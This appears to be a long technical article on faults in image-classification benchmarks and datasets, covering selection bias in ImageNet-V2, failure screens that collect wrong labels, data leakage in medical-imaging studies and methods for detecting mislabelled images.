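Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the matching. ImageNet-V2's makers had about ten votes per image, so each selection frequency was a rough estimate. Because they used these estimates to choose images, the random errors in the votes did not cancel out.

Suppose the coins in one pile always land heads and the coins in another are fair. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, about one in 1,024, their results match the first pile's. But the coins you kept are still fair, so they would land heads only about half the time on further flips.

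Most of the Flickr candidates were poorer examples of their class than ImageNet's images, which had already passed one round of selection. When eight of ten workers ticked a candidate, that vote was therefore more likely to overstate its true selection frequency than the same vote for an ImageNet image. As a result, matching the two sets on observed votes gave the new set a lower true selection frequency.

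Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case with n votes per image:

new set = n/(n + k) × intended mix + k/(n + k) × unfiltered candidates

The number k describes how the true selection frequencies are spread. More votes reduce the bias but never remove it. If k is 4, as in one of their illustrations, the set is 29% unfiltered candidates with ten votes and 9% with forty.

They then measured again, collecting forty new votes per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for those in ImageNet-V2, which had previously seemed to have the higher average. Both figures are higher than before, probably because Engstrom and colleagues admitted only workers with good records. But the bias also appears in the original votes. When they rebuilt the test set using five of those votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14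 points.

To estimate how much of the drop this explains, they reweighted ImageNet-V2 to match the original set's selection frequencies. With the forty new votes, the average drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. Estimates from forty votes are still noisy, so this correction is too small. A standard method for estimating the remaining bias gave a drop of 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true selection frequencies gave 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

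The last figure depends on the model's assumptions, but all three point the same way. Engstrom and colleagues think that differences between individual workers, which they did not model, may explain more of the gap. The correction also lowered the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). Gains on the old test set still carried over to the new images, but there is no longer clear evidence that they were larger there.

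### Images that every model gets right or wrong

Many test images do little to distinguish two models because both get them right or both get them wrong. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 very different models, including a vision transformer and CLIP, on ImageNet's validation set. It calls an image "trivial" if at least ten of the models classified it correctly and "impossible" if at least ten misclassified it. Of the images, 46.0% were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. The remaining 42.5% accounted for most of the differences between models.

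In another experiment, 13 variants of ResNet-18 with an average accuracy of 69% were all right on 48.2% of the images and all wrong on 14.3%. If their errors were independent and all images equally hard, all 13 would be right on about 0.8% of the images and almost never all be wrong.

After Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, many pairs of models shared errors barely more often than chance would predict. Some of this change results from the selection itself, since the removed images were the ones on which the models agreed. Removing them also widens the accuracy gap between two models without adding evidence that one is better. A one-point lead becomes about 2.4 points on the remaining 42.5% of images, but it is still based on roughly the same number of images where the two models differ.

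As models improve, more images become trivial, so benchmark makers look for harder ones. They often run some models on a large pool of images and keep only the ones those models misclassify, a rule called a *failure screen*.

### Why failure screens collect wrong labels

A model can fail an image because the image is hard or because the label is wrong, and a failure screen cannot tell these apart. Guo describes the result with a simple formula:

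share wrong among survivors = overall share wrong × (share of wrong labels that survive) / (share of all images that survive)

Some new test sets keep only images that models misclassified. This screening raises the share of mislabelled images whenever it removes a larger fraction of the correctly labelled images than of the mislabelled ones.

Guo tested this on ImageNet's validation images, using Volkov and colleagues' new labels to identify wrong original labels. Among images with clear annotations, 11.1% had a wrong label. One ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of all images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. The 66 supervised classifiers all misclassified the same 1,892 images, and 61% of those with a clear annotation had a wrong label. Guo's counts imply that this group included about 21% of the mislabelled images but only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. The formula then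 gives 11.1% × 21% / 3.8%, or about 61%.

Only 11% of the remaining images were correctly labelled pictures of a single kind of object that no model recognised, which is what a benchmark maker wants. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a model could have named a different one.

This seems to conflict with Meding and colleagues, who found that label errors were only a minor reason for impossible images. But their automatic error detector misses many errors. Guo used four models to screen images and kept 10.8% of them, close to the size of the impossible group. Of the images kept, 41% had wrong labels. Wrong labels therefore probably account for more of the impossible group than Meding and colleagues thought, though still less than half.

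### Where the fitted curve fails

Across 462 screens, Guo found that the error rate among survivors depended mainly on how many images survived. Approximately,

share wrong among survivors = 1.3 × overall share wrong × (share of images that survive)^(−0.47)

By this formula, if a screen keeps 10% of ImageNet's images, about 43% of those images have wrong labels. Each time the number of kept images is halved, the label error rate is multiplied by about 1.4. Although Guo's curves were fitted only on supervised classifiers, they predicted the error rates for screens built from image-text models to within 2.4 percentage points on average.

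The next table compares predictions with measurements. It covers the rules behind three published benchmarks, applied to ImageNet's validation images, and one screen on ImageNet-V2. The predictions come from fitting the curve separately for each type of screen.

| Screen | Images that survive | Wrong labels, predicted | Wrong labels, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule: four models fail | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
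| ImageNet-Hard's rule: CLIP fails on 324 zoomed crops | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule: ResNet-50 fails, choosing among 200 classes | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2: all 66 classifiers fail | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The curve's prediction is far off for ImageNet-A's rule because that rule lets the model choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. The model can no longer mistake an image for one of the other 800, so fewer images survive. But the restriction removes correctly labelled and mislabelled images at similar rates, so the share of wrong labels rises little. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 6.9% of the images survived and 28% of those had wrong labels, within 4 percentage points of the prediction.

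On CIFAR-10, the strictest screens kept more mislabelled images than predicted. Only 0.8% of the test labels are wrong by Guo's measure, but seven of the 13 images one screen kept were mislabelled. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers rarely misclassify a correctly labelled image, so the screens keep few correctly labelled images.

The curve's error on ImageNet-V2 is less certain. The 66.7% comes from an independent human relabelling. When Guo used two multimodal language models as judges instead, the estimate for the same screen was 53.2%, below the 58.2% predicted for that method. By either estimate, more than half of the images that survived the screen appear to be mislabelled.

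### Audits of ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

Guo audited two released benchmarks directly, because applying a rule to ImageNet's validation images does not show how clean such a benchmark is. A benchmark's makers may have used other images and removed bad ones by hand.

ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images from several datasets, about half of them from ImageNet's validation set. Its makers removed 2,280 other images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. Guo matched 5,646 images to their originals and looked up the new labels. The benchmark accepts no correct label for 32% of the 5,464 images with a clear annotation.

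No such relabelling exists for the sketches and other images in the rest of ImageNet-Hard. One volunteer annotator judged 200 of them without seeing any model's answers and found wrong labels on 41% of the 143 that could be decided. The true rate may be higher, since the annotator accepted four of 14 labels known to be wrong.

ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. The same annotator checked 200 of them and could decide whether the label was right for 140. Of those 140, 10% had wrong labels, with a margin of 5% to 16%. That is no measurable increase over ImageNet's 11.1%, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate increase. ImageNet's error rate for the same 200 classes is only 6.5%, and ImageNet-A's rate ranges from 7% if all 60 unclear images are counted as correct to 37% if all are counted as wrong. After the classifiers had screened the images,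 people picked out clear pictures of single objects, which probably kept the error rate down.

### Errors in other sets derived from ImageNet

Volkov and colleagues estimated label errors in six test sets without relabelling them. They first used their corrected ImageNet labels to measure how often GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g are wrong when they give the same answer. They then counted how often the models' shared answer differed from the label in each of the six test sets, and attributed the excess over the ImageNet rate to wrong labels.

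In ImageNet-V2, for example, the shared answer differed from the label on 11.15% of 6,801 images, compared with 4.74% on ImageNet. The difference of 6.41 percentage points amounts to about 436 images.

| Test set | Images | Estimated minimum of wrong labels | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
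| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 293 | 2.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |

Volkov and colleagues present these figures as lower bounds because the method cannot find errors on images where the two models disagree. But the bounds hold only if the models make shared mistakes as often on the new images as on the original ones, and several of these sets were built to have harder images. The method can also count an image with several objects as an error when both models name a different object from the one in the label. Some of the estimates may therefore be too high.

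Volkov and colleagues also conclude that derived sets amplify ImageNet's label errors, because disagreement rates on those sets are 1.7 to 5.8 times higher than on ImageNet. But the ImageNet rates were calculated with corrected labels and the others were not, so the ratios don't show that the derived sets have more wrong labels. ImageNet-V2 appears to have fewer than the original validation set. The human relabelling that Guo used found 11.9% of ImageNet-V2's labels wrong, while Beyer and colleagues' similar method gives 15.7% for the original set.

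### Scores and rankings after correction

A third of ImageNet-Hard's labels are wrong, which raises doubts about using it to rank models. Guo rescored its ImageNet half in two ways. *Lenient* scoring accepts the correct classes as well as the original label, even where that label is wrong. This raised the best score among 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%.

*Strict* scoring accepts only classes that annotators found in the image. On the 4,767 images that contain any ImageNet class, the same model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The model gained credit for 26% of the images it had originally got wrong, but lost credit for 13% of those it had got right, because its answers had matched wrong labels. Most of the improvement under lenient scoring therefore came from accepting more answers. Strict scoring moved the top ten models by at most two places.

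Apart from any wrong labels, using a model to screen a test set puts that model at a disadvantage in the ranking. ImageNet-Hard was built from images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified, and CLIP ViT-L/14 ranks last of the 103 models under the original labels. Lenient corrections to the whole benchmark raise it only to 98th.

Benchmark makers who select images that classifiers get wrong can avoid many wrong labels by checking those images. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that two relabellings confirmed as correctly labelled pictures of a single class. Models not used in the selection averaged 79% accuracy on the whole validation set, 22% on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444. The confirmed images were therefore still hard, but the check discarded more than nine-tenths of the images selected.

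### A robustness result that changes sign

Corrections can matter more for effective robustness, which compares a model's score with the score predicted from its ImageNet accuracy. Guo fitted the prediction line to 67 supervised classifiers and measured how far above or below it 22 image-text models scored on ImageNet-Hard.

| Images | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | −3.7 points | +2.1 points |
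| ImageNet half, corrected by people | −12.5 points | −8.4 points |
| Other sources, corrected by language models | +6.5 points | +14.7 points |

With the corrected labels, the image-text models go from less robust than expected to more robust than expected on the whole benchmark. On the half that people corrected, they improve but are still much less robust than expected. The reversal therefore depends on the other half, where two multimodal language models chose the labels from classes that an image-text model had helped propose. Leaving out the three models that proposed classes gives nearly the same result (−3.9 to +1.9), but models similar to them could still benefit.

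The positive figure is probably too high for another reason as well. Guo corrected the labels for ImageNet-Hard but predicted each model's score from its accuracy on ImageNet's original labels. Image-text models gain more than supervised classifiers when ImageNet's labels are corrected, so using corrected labels for both test sets would raise the image-text models' predicted scores relative to those of supervised classifiers and probably lower their effective robustness. However, the ImageNet-Hard images were selected using CLIP, which may put related image-text models at a disadvantage and so lower the figure.

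## Cases from competitions, medicine and other applied work

Some published results have depended on a fault in the data or a broken rule. The largest errors come from medical imaging, where researchers have trained and tested classifiers on images of the same patients. This made classifiers that were little better than guessing appear more than 90% accurate. Few of these studies compare types of model, but in a 2026 study that did, leakage hid part of the gap between two types.

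### Too many submissions to ImageNet's server

The labels for ImageNet's 100,000 test images were secret, so teams uploaded their models' answers to a server for scoring. The rules allowed two submissions a week. In 2015 a team at the Chinese company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, lower than Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%, according to The Register (2015). ImageNet (2015) then announced that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, a period in which the rules would have allowed about 48. The team had made more than 40 of those submissions in five days.

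Repeated scoring leaks information about the test set even if no test image enters the training data. A team can submit many similar models and keep the one that happens to score best. It can also choose which ideas to develop based on the scores, in effect using the test set as a validation set.

Picking the highest-scoring of many models raises the score only slightly on a test set this large. At these error rates, scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07 points. If 200 equally good models made independent errors, the top score would be about 0.18 points too high on average, compared with about 0.15 for 48 models. Variants of one model share many errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. The benefit of using test scores to guide development is harder to estimate.

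The organisers declared the score not directly comparable with other teams' results, but did not try to correct it. They also asked Baidu not to submit for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for exceeding the limit. Baidu dismissed Wu after an internal inquiry, and Wu then told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules.

### Brain scans split by slice

Researchers often cut three-dimensional MRI scans into flat slices to get more training examples. If they then divide the slices at random, slices of the same brain end up in both the training and test sets. A network can learn to recognise each person's brain and associate it with a diagnosis, without learning what the disease looks like.

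Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much this matters. They took eight slices from each scan and trained three networks to tell people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. They tested each network with both ways of splitting the data. The table gives the range of scores across the three networks. Guessing would score 50%.

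| Scans | People | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's (OASIS) | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's (ADNI) | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Alzheimer's (small OASIS samples) | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's (PPMI) | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's (Versilia) | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random diagnoses | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

The last row shows that leakage alone can produce high accuracy. Yagis and colleagues gave each person a random diagnosis, so the scans held no information about the label. When the data were split by slice, the classifier still reached about 95% accuracy, because most of the other slices from the same brain as each test slice were in the training set with the same random label.

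Leakage also made a smaller dataset look as good as a larger one, or better. All three networks did worse with 34 people than with 200 when the data were split by person, but with the split by slice, two did better with 34 people and the third did equally well. The order of the networks also changed on the ADNI scans, where a version of VGG16 led ResNet-18 by 1.4 points with the split by person and trailed it by 1.6 with the split by slice. With only 200 people, though, gaps this small may be due to chance.

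At least one published result depended on this fault. Hon and Khan had reported up to 96.25% accuracy on the same 200 people from OASIS and, judging by their code, had split the data by slice. Yagis and colleagues' two similar VGG16 networks scored 94% and 97% with that split but only 66% with the split by person. The team found eight other studies that had clearly split their data by slice, with reported accuracies from 90% to nearly 100%.

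The 30-point drop may somewhat overstate the effect. The networks fitted their training slices almost perfectly but did far worse on slices from new people, so better training might have raised their accuracy under the proper split.

Leakage does not always fully explain a suspiciously high score. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* describes an attempt to replicate a study that reported 99.99% accuracy at telling early mild cognitive impairment from Alzheimer's. The replication scored much higher when it split the data by slice than by person, but even then it reached only 79.55% on that task, so something else must have differed between the two studies.

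The problem persists in recent work. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, a 2025 review, found that only two of 44 studies met all three of its criteria for credible testing. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2026 review, reports that about 31% of studies used slices or patches of scans, and that few of those that used convolutional networks said whether they had kept all of each person's images in the same split of the data. Without that information, readers can't tell whether leakage occurred.

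### Scans of the retina and breast tissue

Optical coherence tomography uses light to make very detailed three-dimensional scans of tissue, so neighbouring slices are nearly identical. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) trained one small network on three public datasets, one of them in two versions.

| Dataset | Split by image | Split by scan or person |
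|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue (AIIMS) | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| Retina (Srinivasan) | 89.9% | 60.3% |
| Retina (Kermany, version 2) | 77.0% | 66.9% |
| Retina (Kermany, version 3) | 73.8% | 67.1% |

The effect was smallest on breast tissue, where even with a proper split the network made few mistakes that a leak could remove.

Version 2 of Kermany's dataset came with training and test sets that overlapped by 92%. Tampu and colleagues' network scored 91.1% on that split. Other researchers, who had not noticed the overlap, published accuracies of 95.6% and 99.1% on it. On version 3, whose training and test sets do not overlap, Tampu and colleagues' network scored 70.4%. However, other teams have reported more than 95% on version 3, so leakage cannot be the only reason Tampu and colleagues' scores differ from the published ones.

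Tampu and colleagues also used random labels to test for leakage. The result for the released version 2 split suggested a leak but was not conclusive (p = 0.071).

### Duplicates in skin-lesion collections

Doctors often photograph a skin lesion more than once. HAM10000, a widely used collection, has 10,015 images of only 7,470 lesions. DermaMNIST, a benchmark of shrunken HAM10000 images, was divided without keeping each lesion's images together. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, obtained the original file names and found that 886 images of 641 lesions overlapped between the training and test sets. Using a similarity search and then checking by eye, they found another 18 pairs that showed the same lesion under different lesion numbers.

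Abhishek and colleagues made two corrected versions of the benchmark. In the first, they moved every image of a lesion that had appeared in more than one split into the training set. The second uses HAM10000 for training and 1,511 separate images from a 2018 competition for testing.

| Version, at 28 by 28 pixels | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Shared lesions moved to training | 82.5% | 83.1% |
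| Separate test images | 67.6% | 67.4% |

Moving images from the test set to the training set removed the leak and raised accuracy by about nine points. The leak itself cannot explain that rise. The training set had grown, and the remaining test images may have been easier, because doctors have more reason to photograph a puzzling lesion several times and the correction took such lesions out of the test. The lower scores on the separate images may also partly reflect harder images. Neither comparison isolates the effect of leakage, because both changed the test images.

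Fitzpatrick17k is a set of 16,577 images from two online atlases of skin disease. Of its 1,425 most similar pairs of images, 1,402 were duplicates and 93 had conflicting diagnoses. The benchmark's makers had also used the same images to decide when to stop training and to compute the final score. After Abhishek and colleagues cleaned the data and made separate test sets, accuracy was 22 points lower on one of the seven original tests and up to 4 points higher on others. The training and test images differ too much between the two versions for these changes to show how much harm the duplicates did.

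### A brain tumour benchmark in 2026

In February 2026 the curator of a popular set of brain tumour scans on Kaggle, a site for sharing data, released a version described as free of duplicates. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (Duong, Maswita and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,269 of that version's 1,600 test images (79%) had a copy in the training set. Many copies were mirrored or rotated, and an ordinary search for near-duplicates can miss such copies. The team's first search had linked only 757 test images to the training set.

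Duong and colleagues also matched the images to an older collection that lists patients, which let them identify scans from the same person. They then trained the same models on two kinds of split. One kept together only the duplicates from their first search, and the other also kept together each known patient's images and the newly found copies. The stricter split lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points for most models. Nearly all of the loss was on images that had a copy or another scan of the same patient in the looser split's training data, which is good evidence that leakage caused it.

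The study mainly tested whether replacing one small layer of a network with a simulated quantum circuit improves accuracy. The circuit lowered accuracy, but leakage made the drop look smaller. When the rest of the network was pretrained and fixed, the quantum version trailed an ordinary layer by 4.4 points with the looser split and 6.0 with the stricter one. When the team trained whole networks from scratch, the gap was about 3 points with the looser split and 8.3 with the stricter one. The quantum versions may have gained more from leakage because they made more mistakes that it could remove.

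Duong and colleagues first estimated that leakage added less than half a point. They compared scores on leaked and unleaked test images, but many of the unleaked ones came from a different source, which made them harder to classify. Their first search also missed many copies.

### Artefacts that reveal the class

A classifier can also score well by using a feature of the image files that happens to correlate with the class. In the Kaggle set, 99% of the scans without a tumour were not 512 by 512 pixels, compared with at most 29% of the scans with one. A simple program given only each image's size, shape and colour format was right about whether the image showed a tumour 91.8% of the time, while always answering "tumour" would be right 75% of the time. Splitting the data by patient did not remove the problem, since the program then scored 93.0%.

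Duong and colleagues also covered the tumours with a plain grey patch. The accuracy of one classifier fell only from 85.6% to 83.0%, and it almost never predicted "no tumour". The patch still showed the tumour's position and rough shape, which help distinguish tumour types, but the classifiers could predict a tumour even when none was visible.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the best-known case of this kind, in which the winning method in PASCAL VOC, an object recognition competition, often relied on an object's context instead of the object itself. The competition's images came from Flickr, and many of the horse photographs carried a copyright watermark, which the method used to identify horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, named such classifiers after Clever Hans,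 a horse that seemed able to count.

Researchers could not detect the classifier's reliance on the watermark from its test score, because the watermark was as useful in the test images as in the training images. They found it with explanation methods, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to the classifier's answer. Applying such a method to a single test image can be enough to show that a classifier is responding to the watermark.

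File formats cause a similar problem in benchmarks for detecting AI-generated images. In some of them, all the real photographs are JPEG files, which lose some detail in compression, while the generated images are stored without loss. A detector can then score well by recognising traces of compression. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on the GenImage benchmark learned both this difference and differences in image size. Removing the two differences made the detectors much more robust to JPEG compression. It also significantly changed how well they recognised images from generators they had not trained on, which many comparisons of detectors are meant to measure.

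Later researchers tried to avoid the problem. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) compressed GenImage's fakes to about the same quality as its real photographs before testing on them. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reported results separately for datasets with compressed and uncompressed real images. The difference did not affect its own detector, but some rival detectors were less consistent.

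### A galaxy classifier that tolerated wrong labels

Not every fault matters much. Tanoglidis, Ćiprijanović and Drlica-Wagner (2020), in *DeepShadows*, trained a small convolutional network to tell very faint galaxies from false detections, such as stray light from nearby stars. They knew some of their labels were wrong, so they randomly flipped more of the training labels to see how much the errors might matter.

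Accuracy fell from 92.0% with no flipped labels to 91.4% when 5% were flipped, 90.9% when 10% were flipped and 88.3% when 33% were flipped. Six other random splits of the data, with no flipped labels, gave accuracies from 91.2% to 92.0%, so flipping 5% of the labels had no larger effect than reshuffling the images. Flipping only the labels of galaxies or only those of false detections gave similar results.

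The flipped labels also did not change the study's main comparison. Even with a third of its training labels flipped, the network scored well above two older methods that had no flipped labels. Those methods, which used measured properties such as brightness and colour instead of images, scored 81.9% and 79.7%.

Overall accuracy did not show that, with 10% of labels flipped, the share of real galaxies the network found fell from 94.4% to 89.7%, while a larger share of the objects it called galaxies were real.

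The experiment provides less information about the errors already in the data, which Tanoglidis and colleagues point out are more likely for very faint or very compact objects. Some of the network's confident "mistakes" on the test set appeared to be real galaxies that people had rejected, so its measured accuracy was probably slightly off even without added noise.

### How common these faults are

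Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers that had reported leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 studies. Many of these studies do not involve images, and the definition of leakage is broad enough to include having no test set and using information that would not be available in practice.

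Such counts cannot show what share of all studies is affected. Kapoor and Narayanan call theirs a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. They suggest in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that the true number is far higher, since systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies sampled. But the list includes only reviews that found problems, and researchers are more likely to search where they already suspect them. Medicine may dominate the list because medical researchers check earlier work more carefully.

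The share of imaging studies with problems varies widely between reviews. The Princeton list reports problems in 17 of 17 studies in a review of satellite imaging, 39 of 50 and 16 of 62 in two radiology reviews, and 18 of 122 in a neuroimaging review. These reviews looked for different faults, so their rates are not directly comparable. The rates may also depend on the quality of the publication. Yagis and colleagues saw leakage mostly in manuscripts that had received little or no peer review, so a rate based on all available papers could overstate the problem in better journals.

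## Tests of detection tools and controls for a fair comparison

Checking every label in a large dataset by hand is expensive, so researchers use programs to find the labels most likely to be wrong. These detectors find most of the errors researchers plant at random, but they miss many real ones, especially labels that confuse similar classes. They can also bias a comparison, because most of them rely on image classifiers and tend to miss the errors those classifiers share. To find out which of two classifiers is better, people often need to check only the images for which the two predict different labels.

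### Precision and recall of a detector

As in searches for near-duplicates, the main measures are precision (here the share of flagged labels that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that the detector flags). Researchers can measure both by planting errors, because they know which labels they changed. They can also run the detector on a real dataset and have people check the flagged images. This measures precision on real errors, but to estimate recall, people must also check a sample of the unflagged images.

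Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, took 10,788 photographs of the retina, half of which showed diabetic eye disease, and switched the labels of 648 (6%). Their detector flagged 980 images, including 488 of the 648, so its recall was 75% and its precision 50%. It wrongly flagged only 4.9% of the correctly labelled images, but this produced 492 false alarms because correct labels outnumbered wrong ones by about 16 to 1. A detector's precision on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its precision on a cleaner one. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, this detector's precision would be only about 14% in a dataset with 1% wrong labels.

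### How confident learning works

Confident learning is the method behind Northcutt and colleagues' audit of ImageNet and nine other datasets. It compares each label with the predictions of a model that did not train on that image. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe several versions. The one in the audit works like this:

1. *Held-out predictions.* Split the data into parts, train a model on all but one of them, and record the probability it gives each class for the images in the remaining part. Repeat until every image has a prediction. A model that had trained on an image might have memorised its wrong label.
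2. *Class thresholds.* For each class, average the model's probability for that class over all the images with that label.
3. *Table of given and likely labels.* Count an image as likely to belong to a class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable one. If none does, leave the image out.
4. *Number of errors.* Scale each row of the table up to the number of images with that label. The cells where the given and likely labels differ then estimate how many labels are wrong.
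5. *Ranking by margin.* Subtract the highest probability for any other class from the probability of the given label. Flag the estimated number of images, starting with the lowest margin.

Here is an invented example with ten images and two classes, so that an image's probability for the other class is whatever remains.

| Given label | Probability of the given label, image by image | Threshold (average) |
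|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.60 |
| dog | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.80 |

The last "fox" has a probability of 0.85 for dog, which is above the dog threshold, so it counts as a likely dog. The last "dog" has a probability of 0.70 for fox and counts as a likely fox. The fourth "fox" has probabilities of 0.45 for fox and 0.55 for dog, both below their thresholds, so it is not counted in the table.

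| Given label | Likely fox | Likely dog |
|---|---|---|
| fox | 3 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 4 |

Scaling the first row from four images to five raises its 1 to 1.25, so the estimated number of wrong labels is 2.25 out of ten. The three lowest margins are −0.70 for the last "fox", −0.40 for the last "dog" and −0.10 for the fourth "fox". Confident learning flags the first two. A simpler rule, which flags every image whose most probable class differs from its label, would also have flagged the fourth "fox", for which the model gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities.

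The thresholds correct for a model that is generally more confident about some classes than others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that the table identifies every wrong label if the noise depends only on the class, each label is more likely on images of its own class than on images of any other class, and errors in the predictions never push a probability across a threshold. Real images often don't meet these conditions. For example, confident learning flagged a correctly labelled airplane because the photograph showed the runway from inside the cockpit.

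### Planted and real errors

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang added class-dependent label errors to CIFAR-10's training set and averaged the results over ten runs. With 20% of the labels wrong, the version of confident learning that flags images directly from the table had a precision of 67% to 70% and a recall of 86% to 88%. With 40% wrong, precision rose to 77% or 78% because there were more errors to find, and recall was 84% to 91%.

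It did worse on real errors. In the audit of ten datasets, people confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged items as errors. The rate ranged from 15% on the handwritten digits of MNIST to 90% on a set of sound clips. It was 20% on CIFAR-10, 26% on CIFAR-100 and 54% on ImageNet.

Confident learning also missed most of the problems in ImageNet. Experts in Northcutt and colleagues' study found a problem with 41% of the 934 flagged images they reviewed, compared with 16% of the unflagged ones. The method flagged only about 11% of the validation set, so these rates imply it caught about a quarter of the problems. If images with a second, unlabelled object don't count as errors, the estimate rises to about a third.

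Guo got similar results with a different detector, which ranked ImageNet's validation images by the average confidence of 66 classifiers in the original label. Of the 3.8% of images with the lowest confidence, 58% had a wrong label according to Volkov and colleagues' relabelling. That precision is good, but these images include only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

Confident learning can still help find badly defined classes, a problem that correcting individual images can't fix. In ImageNet's training set, the largest off-diagonal cell of the table held 645 images labelled "projectile" that looked like missiles, and another held 433 labelled "missile" that looked like projectiles. The method also flagged "maillot", which appears twice in the list of classes.

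### Methods based on training behaviour

Networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so a network's scores for an image during training can reveal a labelling error. One method, *area under the margin*, records each image's margin on every pass through the training data, using the network's raw scores instead of probabilities. A correctly labelled frog soon has a positive margin, because the network learns to recognise it from other frogs. The margin of a frog labelled "truck" tends to stay negative until the network memorises that label. The method averages each image's margin over all passes, so mislabelled images get low averages.

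Zhang and colleagues' detector for retinal photographs instead tracks each image's loss over eight passes. It summarises these losses in six numbers, such as the average loss and the size of the largest drop, and uses them to sort the images into two groups. Most of the errors it missed were on poor photographs or ones with small signs of disease. The researchers corrected the labels of the 980 flagged images and retrained their classifier, and its best accuracy rose from 95.93% to 96.50%. That is eight more correct answers on 1,400 test images, which could easily be due to chance.

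Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared 25 versions of detectors of wrong labels in 17 settings, ten of them with images. They had each detector flag as many labels as were actually wrong and measured the share of wrong labels it missed. Under this rule, precision and recall both equal 100% minus the share missed. The first four columns of results below are for CIFAR-10 images, and the last is for food photographs from the web.

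| Detector | Uniform errors, 20% | Pair noise, 20% | Human errors, 9% | Human errors, 40% | Web errors, 18.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of averaged probabilities | 7.2% | 6.1% | 23.4% | 12.6% | 35.1% |
| Area under the margin | 7.1% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 13.1% | 37.7% |
| Loss at the end of training | 9.0% | 13.3% | 33.9% | 15.8% | 43.8% |
| Confident learning | 23.8% | 23.1% | 52.5% | 27.8% | 66.3% |

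The detector in the first row averages the network's probabilities over all passes before taking the margin. It was near the top in almost every setting, though not always the best, and Pickler and colleagues recommend it when the type of noise is unknown. Every detector in the table missed a larger share of the 9% of human errors than of the uniform ones. A test with uniform noise alone would therefore make these tools look better than they are on real data.

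The rule puts confident learning at a disadvantage because the number of images to flag is normally part of its output. Pickler and colleagues therefore also ran a comparison using that number for both confident learning and the detector in the first row. Confident learning still missed more of the 9% of human errors than the detector did (55% compared with 45%) and more of the web errors (68% compared with 40%).

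Held-out predictions, which require training several extra models, usually did not help the other methods either, possibly because each extra model trains on less data. Under pair noise, area under the margin missed 8.3% of the errors when the network had trained on the images and 18.7% when it had not. These results depend on stopping training before the network has memorised many wrong labels, and Pickler and colleagues chose the stopping point with a noisy validation set.

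### Finding errors after a model has memorised them

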